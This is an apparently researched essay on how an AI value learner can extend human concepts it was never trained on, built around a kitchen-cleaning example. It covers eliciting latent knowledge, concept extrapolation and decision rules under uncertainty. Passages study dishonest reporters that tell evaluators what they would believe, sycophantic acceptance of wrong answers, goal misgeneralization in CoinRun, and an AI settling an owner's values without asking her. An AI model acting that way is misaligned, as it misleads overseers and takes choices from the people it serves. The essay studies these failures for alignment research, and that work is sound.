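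A few factual answers seem too little to teach a reporter how far to extend human concepts. Suppose an AI surgeon turns somebody's pet dog into its exact mirror image. All the organs work, but many of the molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and the dog will starve because it now has the wrong ones to live on any food on Earth. A reporter that says the dog is healthy has stretched the concept too far. But most people would accept that a mirror-image diamond is still the same diamond, and moving or rotating the dog does it no harm. To tell which changes matter, the reporter has to know what people value in dogs and in diamonds, and its training answers were about plain facts. It needs this knowledge either to extend human concepts correctly without limit or to decide where to stop extending them.

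Critics reply that the argument brings back the ambiguous cases it began by excluding. ELK, as Christiano and colleagues define it, covers only questions with clear answers. Swapping the diamond for a fake is clearly theft, while replacing its atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case that they set aside. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, and the AI could look for plans that leave the diamond unambiguously in the vault. The argument's defenders answer that recognising an ambiguous case already requires knowing what people value, though they concede they have no formal proof.

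The critics seem right about the vault, where many cases have a clear answer even though no human can see it. The remaining cases are more like the mirror-image dog. For example, whether a floor with invisible poison on it counts as clean depends on what the owner wanted from a clean floor.

### The 2026 impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves an impossibility result, though for a version of the problem in which the human and the AI share an ontology. The paper represents the world as a causal influence diagram, a network with arrows from causes to effects, whose variables include the AI's answer and the score it receives. An answer is honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable. An evaluator makes her own best guess and gives the AI a score of 1 if its answer matches hers and 0 if not.

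The theorem assumes that the evaluator is always right in the training situations but wrong in some other situation. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning it may produce any agent that gets the best possible score in every training situation. Friedl and colleagues prove that such a strategy may produce, instead of an honest agent, one that reports what the evaluator would believe.

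The proof compares an agent that aims to match the truth with one that aims to match the evaluator. During training, the evaluator's best guess is always the truth, so the same answers are best for both goals and both agents get perfect scores. An indifferent strategy may therefore produce either agent. They give different answers only when the evaluator is wrong. For example, both might learn to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's flawless labels, then differ on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to find.

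Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger result for cases where the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the AI can learn to predict them. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest, because honest answers no longer get the best score.

The main theorem establishes that dishonesty is possible, but not how likely it is. It depends heavily on the assumption of indifference, which real training may not satisfy, because networks tend to learn some solutions more readily than others and designers can add penalties or use tools that look inside the network. The theorem shows that designers need some such reason for training to prefer honest agents, but not whether any of the available reasons is good enough.

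Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI's model contains the same variables as the true model of the environment, and that developers and AI share a language in which each question refers to exactly one variable. They acknowledge that this excludes ontology mismatch. Without the assumption, it isn't clear how to define honesty. For example, an AI whose model contains no ghosts has no most probable value to report when somebody asks whether the ghosts are happy. The result still matters for value learners with richer models, because a method that could handle every mismatch would also have to work when the models match.

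### Telling the AI how good its evaluator is

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a training method meant to give the AI such a reason. Each training example comes with a plain-language description of the evaluator who gave the feedback, including her faults. After training, designers give the AI a description of a better evaluator than any described in the training data, and hope that it behaves as that evaluator would want. Like the human belief models discussed earlier, the method uses information about an evaluator's limits, but it leaves the AI to work out what follows from them.

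Harris and colleagues tested this on two small language models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political articles with a strongly or moderately progressive or conservative slant, labelled each article with its slant, and then asked the model for unbiased writing. An automated grader judged it even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled labels. Before any training on slanted articles, the model scored 82.0%, so the labels recovered a little less than half of the lost even-handedness. Harris and colleagues treat the result only as an indication, because the grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the articles.

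In the other experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to say whether a user's proposed answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. It received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s measured how much the evaluator liked agreement. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the model saw a label describing how suggestible the evaluator was. The test used a label for an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all.

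| Training | Rate of accepting wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages in the last row combine nine training runs with different results. Six learned to follow the label, and three stayed as likely to agree as the original model.

This is an easier task than ELK. Whenever s was below 1, the model got more reward for rejecting a wrong answer, so it saw many examples in which honesty was rewarded and only had to continue the pattern. Harris and colleagues also knew exactly how their feedback was biased and could describe the bias in the labels. Developers can't describe an error in their feedback that they don't know about, although they might be able to describe its likely causes, such as an evaluator who sees only the video.

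Neither experiment involves a mismatch of concepts. A small model has the concept of a correct sum, and its training data includes plenty of political writing from every side. For the kitchen, designers could train the model on feedback from people who know different amounts about floors, then ask it to answer as someone who knows everything about floors would. Nobody has tested whether a model can extend the pattern to knowledge that no evaluator in its training data had.

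### An honest answer about a clean floor

Suppose elicitation works and the owner has a reporter that is a perfect direct translator. The AI plans to spray the kitchen floor, which will leave a residue, and she asks whether the floor will be clean. The reporter's answer is yes. That answer is honest because her concept of cleanliness doesn't include residue, and a human simulator would have given the same one. She approves the plan no matter how harmful the residue is.

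If she asks whether her child will be well tomorrow, the translator answers no and the simulator answers yes. Like the ontology map, elicitation covers hazards whose effects she has concepts for, but she also has to think to ask about those effects.

Optimists argue that this covers nearly everything, because events that people can't understand are harmful only if they have consequences that people do understand. For example, microscopic machines might nudge apparently random events in people's brains so that they make decisions they would otherwise have rejected. An honest AI could report that the events aren't random and that they push people towards certain decisions, without having to explain the machines. People could then ask mainly about a few broad matters, such as whether they are safe and free to think things through. If the answers are good, they can learn about the rest later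 and judge it then.

This argument works well for injuries, thefts and manipulation, which make up much of what people fear from a powerful AI. It works less well when the outcome is irreversible, since the owner may learn too late that she objects to it. It also doesn't cover an outcome that is bad in a way she has no concept for. If w were −1 for a reason unconnected with illness, smell or anything else she could name, she could ask every question she knows how to ask and get only good news.

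She could still ask whether the plan involves anything she would object to if she understood it. The question uses only her own words, but the AI can't answer it just by translating what it knows about the world, because that knowledge doesn't determine w. It would have to predict how she would extend her values to residue, or explain residue to her and find out.

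## Extending values to distinctions the human never drew

To predict how the owner would extend her values to residue, an AI needs some account of how a value carries over to a distinction that its holder never drew. People have often had to extend old concepts in this way. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an alignment researcher, says the everyday idea of a hot or cold day led to both the physicist's temperature, which relates energy to entropy, and the sensation that neuroscientists study. But when relativity replaced Newtonian physics, the old concept of energy had only one serious successor.

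Armstrong uses "model splintering" to mean the breakdown of features or concepts when somebody moves from one world model to another. Concept extrapolation means extending those features or concepts to the new model. Cases range from easy ones, such as deciding whether a repainted car is still a car, to hard ones, such as changes in what we think the world consists of.

### When a value carries over and when it splinters

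Armstrong describes a model as three things, M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the model uses. E is the set of environments, or combinations of feature values, in which the model is valid. Q is a probability distribution over those environments, which can be used to predict some features from others. For a gas, F might contain pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance. Q would then express the ideal gas law, and E would cover everyday conditions, where the law is roughly accurate.

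A new model M* = {F*, E*, Q*} refines the old one if it covers all the same environments and is better in some way, such as accuracy. A function q connects the two. It takes each environment in some part of E*, called E*₀, to the old environment that it corresponds to, and every old environment has at least one counterpart. For example, physicists refined the ideal gas law by adding a feature for the volume that the molecules themselves take up. One litre of gas at a given temperature and pressure is a single environment in the old model. In the new one, it could be a litre of nitrogen or a litre of oxygen, and q simply forgets which. (This makes q a simple kind of ontology map.)

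Suppose R is a reward function on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R* on the new features that gives the same rewards wherever the old model applied:

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

This equation doesn't constrain R* outside E*₀, so Armstrong looks only at natural refactorings, the ones that are also simple to express in the new features. If the natural refactorings roughly agree throughout E*, the value carries over to the new model. If they disagree somewhere, the refinement splinters the reward function.

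The two senses of "clean" in the kitchen example show how this happens. The owner has only ever scrubbed, so her model has a single feature, "clean", whose value from 0 to 1 is also her reward. The AI's model has two features in its place: D, freedom from dirt, and S, freedom from foreign substances. On a scrubbed floor, dirt is the only foreign substance, so D and S are always equal. Any mixture

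R*_α = αD + (1 − α)S, with α between 0 and 1,

then fits all her judgements. The spray removes all the dirt but covers the floor with a film, so D is 1 and S is 0.

| Floor | D | S | Only dirt counts (α = 1) | Equal weights (α = 0.5) | All substances count (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half scrubbed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Scrubbed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sprayed | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

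The sprayed floor's value, α, equals 1.0 + w, where w is the unknown value of the residue, so w = α − 1. The AI should spray only if α is above 0.8. More examples of scrubbed floors would give the AI no information about α.

Knowing about residue isn't enough to splinter "clean". If every floor the AI will ever deal with is scrubbed, D and S never differ, and all the candidates recommend the same actions. Once the spray is available, D and S can differ and the candidates can disagree. This means an AI whose model contains a million features can ignore the distinctions between any that stay together in every plan it is considering.

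Armstrong noticed the same thing in image recognition. He describes pictures that show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one. A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could sort the pictures equally well by the upper-left curve of either digit, or by hundreds of other details. Once the program sees pictures with a zero above a one, it can tell that the top and bottom digits are the features that can vary independently.

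### Which extensions count as natural

Without the restriction to natural refactorings, every change would splinter every value. The AI could suppose that the owner likes clean floors until next Tuesday and dirty ones afterwards, which fits all her past behaviour. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised this problem with Armstrong. Bitcoin's blockchain, the public record of its transactions, gets longer every day, so each day differs from all past experience in at least one respect. A wish for a high bank balance might then extend to a wish for a low one once the blockchain reaches a certain length.

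Armstrong replied that a huge number of extensions are always possible, but people would find few of them acceptable. If nothing relevant has changed and the person's behaviour contains no hint of a reversal, the AI should ignore the possibility, as scientists ignore suggestions that a law of nature will flip on an arbitrary date. That seems right. But Filan also observed that a longer blockchain and the end of all human consciousness are both new features, and that people judge the first trivial and the second terrible because of their values. A preference for simple extensions rules out arbitrary reversals, but it doesn't identify which features matter.

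The simplicity of a rule also depends on the features used to state it. A rule that is short when "temperature" is a feature may be long when the feature is "distance from normal temperature". Two AIs with equally accurate models could therefore disagree about which extensions of the human's values are natural.

An AI that refines its model in stages can miss the splintering. Suppose it first meets sprayed floors when its model includes dirt but not residue. "Clean" then has one natural extension, freedom from dirt, and the AI adopts D as the owner's value for all floors. When it later discovers residue, D is still well defined, so the AI finds nothing to resolve, even though the owner's judgements of scrubbed floors never favoured D over S. To avoid this, the AI has to compare each new model with the one in which she gave her feedback, rather than with its own latest version of her values.

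### Experiments with faces and coins

In practice, concept extrapolation means generating the candidate extensions, then choosing among them or asking a person to choose. In 2022, Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, released HappyFaces, a set of images for testing this. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes the task, in which a program trains on labelled photographs where every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" written on it and every unsmiling face has "SAD". The program also receives unlabelled photographs, some of which combine a smile with "SAD" or an unsmiling face with "HAPPY". It has to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text.

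A program that reads only the text, and gives the same answers for both tasks, scores 100% on one and 50% on the other. That averages 75%, so only scores above 75% are informative. Aligned AI reported a score of 92.5% when a tenth of the unlabelled photographs were mixed, and an average of 90.3% over proportions from 0 to 30%. Once the program has both classifiers, a person can say which label is right for a single mixed photograph. Her answer settles what the original labels meant, and therefore how to classify the other mixed photographs.

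Aligned AI compared its method with one from *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), which trains several classifiers to fit the labelled data while differing from one another on the unlabelled data. That paper also bounds the cost of choosing among them. To pick the best of N classifiers with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

m = 2(log 2N − log δ)/Δ²

labels for randomly chosen examples, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best classifier and the next best. With two candidates and 95% confidence, this comes to 36 labels if the gap is 50 percentage points, and about 3,500 if it is 5. Versions of a person's values that differ only in rare situations would therefore take a great many random questions to separate. It is much cheaper to ask about a case on which the candidates disagree, as long as the AI has generated the right candidate in the first place.

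Aligned AI then moved from photographs to CoinRun, a simple platform game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so the training rewards fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well. When tested on levels with the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level.

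Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) to *CoinRun*. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any rewards, and ACE generated two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person then saw an image typical of each function and picked the correct function. The agent trained for a further 100,000 steps using its own estimate of that reward. In another version, nobody made the choice, and the agent pursued the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

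| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Untrained, always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of the two candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The untrained agent's score is high because so many coins lie on the way. Standard training raised it by less than 4 percentage points, while ACE with one human answer raised it by about 16. In one level, the ACE agent turned back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

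Still, the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels would have done, so it is hard to tell how many failures came from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from monsters and lava. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check. One commenter on HappyFaces thought the photographs tested something closer to sorting than to values, since a program could divide them into four groups and then try both ways of pairing the groups.

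The main limitation for unmodelled outcomes is that the people in these experiments already had both concepts. They knew what a smile and a coin were, and could easily see which image matched their intention. But if an AI showed the owner a typical floor for each value of α, she might see two identical photographs of a spotless floor.

Armstrong has since widened the project. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), a plan from August, divides the problem into three parts. An AI has to recognise that a situation is new in a way that matters to values, work out which features to use in judging it, and reach a good decision that it can then criticise and improve. The plan lists solutions to all three as still to be produced.

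Picking the features is hard because how an outcome is described can determine how it is judged. In an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Someone told only that Diogenes was holding a pale little creature with two legs and not much intelligence might have thought it was a child. An AI that describes the residue as "a thin protective layer" has made a similar choice of features.

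Armstrong is also wary of tests like his own. ACE separated tanks from gloomy weather in a set of photographs where every tank appeared under cloud. But a modern image model might pass that test just because its training data included enough tanks and forests, without extending any concept to a new situation.

Better general intelligence might not solve this problem. Scientists could refine the concept of heat and discard the concept of a vital force, keeping whatever predicted well. An AI with the goal of preventing suffering can't discard "suffering" when the concept stops being useful for prediction. The AI has to redefine the concept, and Armstrong argues that this involves moral choices that no amount of observation could settle.

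### Who owns the air above a farm

Courts sometimes extend a concept in public and give their reasons. Under an old common-law maxim, whoever owned a piece of land owned everything above it, up to the heavens. The lack of an upper limit did no harm while disputes were about overhanging branches and roofs. A rule that gave owners the air only as far up as they could use it would have settled those disputes the same way.

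The two rules led to different results once there were aircraft. During the Second World War, military planes flew 83 feet above Thomas Lee and Tinie Causby's chicken farm in North Carolina. About 150 chickens died, many by flying into the walls in fright, and the couple had to give up the business. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court decided that the old doctrine "has no place in the modern world", since it would allow countless landowners to sue over every flight across the country. But it also held that landowners own as much of the air as they can occupy or use in connection with the land. The flights were so low and frequent that they took some of the Causbys' property, so the government owed them compensation.

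Kaj Sotala, who has written about how AIs might learn human concepts, uses this case as a precedent for extending a concept to something its users never imagined. The judges could make progress by considering what ownership was for. Farmers need the air just above their barns to keep chickens, but not the air at 10,000 feet. Studying more closely what people had meant by "land" wouldn't have helped, because nobody had meant anything about aircraft.

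An AI could treat "clean" in the same way. If the owner wants clean floors mainly for her family's health, a poisonous film would defeat that purpose, though an inert one wouldn't. She may also want clean floors because she likes them bare, and then the AI has to weigh one purpose against the other. The judges had to weigh farming against aviation, but they had the authority to do it, and both sides could argue their case first. A cleaning AI that settled α by itself would have no such authority, and the owner wouldn't know there was anything to argue about.

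### Growing awareness in decision theory

Economists have studied how a rational person should respond to discovering a possibility she had never conceived of. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't cover this, because it only shifts probability among possibilities she already has. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism, under which a discovery leaves the relative likelihoods of the old events unchanged.

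Suppose the owner thinks the spray has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of doing nothing. She then learns that it might instead damage the floor, and gives this a 20% chance. The rule doesn't determine the 20%, but it shrinks the old possibilities to 72% and 8%, so the first is still nine times as likely as the second.

Karni and Vierø treat utility in a similar way. The person keeps her preferences among gambles over familiar outcomes, so the utilities of those outcomes keep their relative sizes. Their theory doesn't constrain the utility of the new outcome, which depends on the preferences she turns out to have once she is aware of it. For a value learner, this is a sensible way to protect what it already knows, though it doesn't determine w. Learning about residue, for example, shouldn't change how much the owner prefers a spotless floor to a slightly dirty one when neither has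 any residue.

It also assumes that the familiar outcomes still exist after the discovery. "A clean floor" may not, because once the owner distinguishes D from S, the old utility no longer belongs to a single outcome. The rule about likelihoods can fail too. If the owner learns that the spray contains a powerful solvent, she has discovered a new danger and also gained evidence that the spray works, so the ratio of nine to one should rise.

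*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) analyses a person who observes something that none of her current causal models can explain, and who then falls back on models she had ruled out. In one example, a colonial governor in India paid a bounty for dead cobras. People began to breed cobras for the money, some of the snakes escaped, and the city ended up with more snakes than before, so the governor could see that his model was wrong. In another example, a tribe prays every morning so that the sun will rise. It has never missed a day, so it never observes anything that would contradict the belief. The paper shows that people may fail to reach correct beliefs, or even stable behaviour, after infinitely many attempts.

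An owner who always sprays could be in the tribe's position if the harm is slow and she has nothing to compare it with. Her mistake may also be of a harder kind than the governor's. He didn't know that people would breed snakes, but he already disliked snakes. Halpern and colleagues model utility as a variable caused by the other variables. This works for new causes of familiar harms, such as a residue that makes a child ill, but it takes the value of a new kind of harm as given.

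### Giving a new state the average value

In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that repeats a task in episodes of fixed length and estimates the value of every state it is aware of. When the agent reaches a state it had no representation of, it gives that state the average value of the states it already knew, then improves the estimate as it revisits the state.

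The agent chooses its actions using optimistic estimates, which should never be lower than the true values. If it overrates a state, it goes there and discovers its mistake, but if it underrates a state, it may never return to find out. So the average it assigns to an unknown state must be at least as high as that state's true value. Zhu and colleagues assume that, with high probability, no unknown state is worth more than the average known one. They call this the homeland condition, by analogy with a spacecraft leaving its home planet. They show that the guarantee of optimism can fail if the agent uses any fixed fraction of the average instead.

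Under these assumptions, they bound the agent's regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with the best possible policy. For T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions, the regret is at most of the order of

√(H³SAT) + H⁴SA + H²S√T,

ignoring logarithms. This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and at a rate comparable to that of the best methods for agents that know all the states from the start. The shrinking can take a long time, however. Take 10 steps, 100 states, 10 actions and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. If the hidden constants are 1, the bound is larger than the greatest loss the agent could possibly suffer until it has completed nearly three million episodes.

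Using the average as the estimate for an unknown state suits an agent that can safely learn by trial and error. In this model, every episode restarts from the same point, and every visit to a state reveals its reward. But a poisoned toddler doesn't recover before the next cleaning, and an owner who can't see the residue gives the AI no feedback about it. The homeland condition makes this worse for a value learner, because if unknown states are usually worse than average, the estimate is too high, and the AI may not get a second visit to correct it.

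The average also depends on how finely the model divides up familiar states. The owner's model contains an unwashed floor worth 0, a scrubbed one worth 0.8 and a spotless one worth 1.0, with an average of 0.6. An AI that gives the residue-covered floor this value will scrub, which is the right decision if w is −1. If she instead distinguishes five kinds of spotless floor by their shine, each worth 1.0, the average rises to 0.83. The AI then sprays, even though the distinctions in shine have no bearing on how poisonous the residue is.

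### What would make an extension correct

Even after the AI has used simplicity and past feedback to narrow down α as far as it can, several values may remain. It isn't obvious what would make 0.6 correct rather than 0.95.

Perhaps the owner would discover the right value if she reflected under ideal conditions, with all the relevant facts, unlimited time and no errors of reasoning. Some philosophers define what is good for a person as roughly what a fully informed version of her would want for her. This view handles a poisonous residue easily, because once she knows what it does to her toddler, she will object to it strongly without needing any new values. It also explains how she could be wrong about the residue today.

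A harmless film is a harder case. She might first learn how many industrial chemicals end up in people's homes, come to think of a clean floor as a bare one, and settle on an α of 0.6. Or she might first learn that every floor carries traces of soap, wax and skin, find the idea of a bare floor absurd, and settle on 0.95. She ends up knowing the same facts either way, but in the first case she wants the AI to scrub and in the second she wants it to spray. A defender of the view would have to show that ideal reflection leads to the same α whatever order she learns the facts in, or that one order is the correct one.

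Armstrong doubts that reflection leads to one fixed set of values. He said on AXRP that there is no "true essence of human value" to find. People have fragments of values from many situations, and these contradict one another as soon as anyone tries to formalise them, so extending them is partly a matter of choice. He gives the example of the declaration that all men are created equal, which leads fairly directly to votes for women, though its drafters did not intend that at all.

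If people partly choose their values for new outcomes, the AI can't discover α by studying the owner more closely, and shouldn't claim to have done so. That seems right for the harmless film, where the owner could decide either way without making a mistake. But if she chose an α of 1 for the poisonous residue because nobody had mentioned the toddler, she would be mistaken by standards she already holds. Armstrong aims only to reach one of the adequate extensions of her values, and he thinks there are many, but the AI still needs a way to tell which extensions are inadequate. And if α is the owner's to choose, an AI that sprays before she has considered the matter has taken that choice from her.

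It might be better to decide by the person's own standards for revising her beliefs. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, takes this approach to Wentworth's ghosts, considering how people might react to learning that there are none. Someone who wanted her ancestors' ghosts to be happy might conclude that she had been caring about nothing, and stop, or she might decide that what mattered was honouring the dead, and keep tending their graves. Her own way of handling such discoveries might favour one of these reactions, even though the fact that ghosts don't exist favours neither on its own.

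An AI can look for these standards in how the owner has changed her mind before. Perhaps she once learned that a spotless chopping board can carry bacteria from raw chicken, and stopped calling such boards clean. Perhaps she also learned that her dishwasher leaves a film of rinse aid on the glasses, but still called them clean. Both the board and the glasses were free of dirt but not of foreign substances, yet she reacted differently. The simplest explanation is that she cares about invisible substances only when they can make somebody ill. This puts w near −1 for the poisonous residue and near 0 for the inert film, so the AI should scrub in the first case and spray in the second.

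This approach has a practical advantage for a value learner because past changes of mind leave evidence, while ideal reflection and choices the owner hasn't made yet do not. But bad standards produce bad extensions. If the owner dismisses every hazard she can't see, following her standards means spraying poison around her child. Most people would want the AI to argue with her, which brings back some of the idealisation. The standards may also splinter because, as Armstrong points out, what counts as extending a concept well is itself a value judgement that has to extend to new situations.

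Her reactions to chopping boards and glasses would be little help in judging a residue that made everyone in the house slightly more placid for life without making anyone ill. She has never had to decide whether that counts as harm. She could reflect on it, or simply choose, but the timing would matter. If the AI sprays first and asks her afterwards, the residue will already have made her more placid, so she will probably say she doesn't mind.

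## Acting while the value of an outcome is unknown

Suppose the owner is out, the floor needs cleaning before she gets back, and the AI is uncertain about w, the value of the residue. Based on her past reactions, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to w = 0 and 0.1 to w = −1. Spraying then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.0 = 0.9. Scrubbing is worth 0.8 in either case, so an AI that maximises expected value sprays. An AI that picks the action with the best worst case scrubs, because spraying could be worth 0.0.

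Scrubbing reduces value by 0.1 on average, but it ensures that the AI never poisons the toddler. The worst-case rule ignores the size of this loss, and would recommend scrubbing even if the probability of w = −1 were one in a billion. Maximising expected value also takes the danger into account, since the AI switches to scrubbing once that probability passes 0.2.

The number of floors may matter too. If AIs use the same spray in a million kitchens with toddlers, it probably harms all the toddlers or none. Spraying is worth 900,000 on average and scrubbing 800,000, but spraying has a 10% chance of being worth nothing. Somebody who would take that gamble for one floor might refuse it for a million. Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected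 utility theory, along with unbounded value, incommensurable goods and imprecise probabilities. The AI faces imprecise probabilities too, because it has little basis for choosing 10% over 25%, and 25% would reverse its decision.

### When one hypothesis dominates the average

Suppose the AI also considers the hypothesis that w is 1,000, perhaps because the residue does some enormous good that nobody has thought of. It gives this a probability of 0.001, which it takes from w = 0. The expected value of spraying is now

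1.0 + 0.899 × 0 + 0.1 × (−1) + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.9.

The new hypothesis adds 1.0 to the average, more than the value of a scrubbed floor. Even if the AI gave all the remaining probability to w = −1, spraying would be worth 1.001, so the AI would spray while 99.9% sure it was poisoning a child. If the hypothesis were w = −1,000 instead, the AI would scrub even if it were 99.9% sure the residue was harmless.

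A value learner can't easily avoid such hypotheses, because the owner's feedback puts no limit on w. If the AI also considers w = 10,000 with probability 0.0001, w = 100,000 with probability 0.00001, and so on, each hypothesis adds another 1.0 to the average, which grows without limit.

Part of the trouble is that utilities have no natural scale. *Loudness* (Fallenstein and Stiennon, 2014) considers an agent that is unsure which preferences are the true ones. Its expected utility isn't well defined, because many utility functions represent the same preferences, and the choice among them can change what the agent does. In the kitchen example, we could multiply every utility under w = −1 by ten. The hypothesis would still describe the same preferences, with a scrubbed floor now worth 8 and a sprayed floor still worth 0. But the average value of scrubbing across the two original hypotheses would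 rise from 0.8 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.52, which beats the 0.9 for spraying.

The kitchen example normally avoids this because every hypothesis values cleanliness at 1 per unit. On that common scale, w = 1,000 specifies how much cleanliness the owner would give up for the residue. When the hypotheses disagree about what "clean" means, they may share no feature that fixes the scale.

### Common scales and bargains

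One remedy is to rescale the candidate utility functions before averaging them. The post *intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory* looks for a general rule that combines the candidates and their probabilities into a single utility function. It covers only the case where the agent never gets evidence about which candidate is right.

A simple way to rescale is to assign 0 to the worst available option and 1 to the best under each hypothesis. Suppose the AI can also leave the floor unwashed, which is worth 0.

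| w | Probability | Scrubbing, rescaled | Spraying, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0.8 | 1 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0008 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.819 | 0.900 |

The AI still sprays, but no longer because of the extreme hypothesis. If it raised the probability of w = −1 to 0.5 and lowered the probability of w = 0 by the same amount, it would scrub.

Rescaling treats a real catastrophe the same way as an inflated number. If w is −1,000 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, rescaling gives spraying a score of 0.999 and scrubbing 0.800, so the AI sprays. If the residue could do a thousand times as much harm as a clean floor does good, most people would want the AI to take that risk seriously.

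The result can also depend on options that nobody would choose. Suppose w = 0 and w = −1 are equally likely. After rescaling, scrubbing averages 0.9 and spraying averages 0.5. Then the AI notices that it could also apply ten coats of spray, which would be worth −9 under w = −1. Compared with that, one coat is nearly as good as scrubbing. Its rescaled value under w = −1 rises from 0 to 0.92, which raises its average to 0.96, so the AI applies one coat.

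Bargaining is another way to avoid comparing scales. The AI treats each hypothesis about her values as a party to a negotiation, with a bargaining weight equal to the hypothesis's probability. It then applies John Nash's solution for real negotiations. Each party's gain over what it would get without an agreement is raised to the power of its weight, and the AI chooses the option that maximises the product of the results. Multiplying one party's utilities by ten multiplies every product by the same factor, so the choice doesn't change.

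Suppose w = 0 has probability 0.9, w = −1 has probability 0.1, and the floor stays unwashed without an agreement. The bargaining solution is then to spray with probability 0.5. Adding an extreme hypothesis, w = 1,000 with probability 0.001, raises this only to about 0.504. But a coin flip is an odd way to decide whether to spray, because there is only one owner and at most one hypothesis about her is true. It might be fair if two people wanted different things. The solution also depends on what happens without an agreement. If the AI would scrub the floor anyway, any chance of spraying is a loss under w = −1, so the AI always scrubs.

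### Goals written before anyone had seen lava

All these rules start from probabilities for w, which the example has so far assumed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for working out which parts of a goal an AI should be unsure about. The method assumes that a designer writes a reward function with particular situations in mind, and that the function leads to good behaviour in those situations. The AI should treat the function as evidence about what the designer wants, and should expect it to be less reliable in other situations.

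Let r be the true worth of each feature, r̃ the reward function the designer wrote, and M̃ the environment she had in mind. Let f̃ be the average features of the behaviour that r̃ produces in M̃. The chance that she writes r̃ increases with how good that behaviour really is:

P(r̃ | r, M̃) ∝ exp(β r·f̃).

As in the formula for her choices between floors, β measures how reliable she is. By Bayes' rule, the AI's belief about the true reward function is

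P(r | r̃, M̃) ∝ P(r) · exp(β r·f̃) / Z(r),

where Z(r) adds up the same exponential for every reward function she might have written instead.

Suppose the owner wrote her goal when the household had only a scrubbing brush, and gave cleanliness a worth of 1 and residue a worth of 0. No behaviour in that kitchen could leave a residue, so the residue entry of f̃ is zero for every goal she might have written. This zero multiplies w in both exp(β r·f̃) and Z(r), so the AI remains as uncertain about w as before, whereas an AI that took the goal literally would conclude that w = 0.

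Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. Her training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is also 5% lava, which her reward function doesn't penalise, so a robot that follows the written reward may drive straight through it. With inverse reward design, the robot keeps many possible values for lava, plans for the worst of them, and goes around. It entered the lava in a smaller share of runs than the robot that followed the written reward.

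In a harder version, the robot has no lava detector and receives each square as a list of 50 numbers. The designer collects 1,000 examples of targets, dirt and grass, and fits a reward to them. When she fits it directly to the numbers, the results are much the same as in the simple version. When a classifier first sorts every square into one of the three known types, all the methods do much worse, partly because the classifier can mistake lava for a target. Methods that use an ontology map risk a similar failure. If the AI translates a strange outcome into a familiar human concept before estimating how uncertain it is about the outcome's value, it may lose the evidence that the outcome is strange.

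The robot needs a cautious planner as well as uncertainty, because averaging over reward functions amounts to planning with their mean. The researchers sampled reward functions from the robot's beliefs and had it plan for the worst one. It could use a single worst reward function for the whole route, or the worst one for each square. The second method is more cautious and worked better, because at least one sampled function was likely to give lava a low reward, even if no single function gave every kind of square a low reward.

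We also need a reference point to compare worst cases. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, so we can measure every option relative to some standard option under each hypothesis. The table shows how the choice of standard option changes the decision when w is either 0 or −1.

| Option that counts as zero | Worst case for spraying | Worst case for scrubbing | Choice |
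|---|---|---|---|
| Unwashed floor | 0.0 | 0.8 | Scrub |
| Scrubbed floor | −0.8 | 0.0 | Scrub |
| Sprayed floor | 0.0 | −0.2 | Spray |

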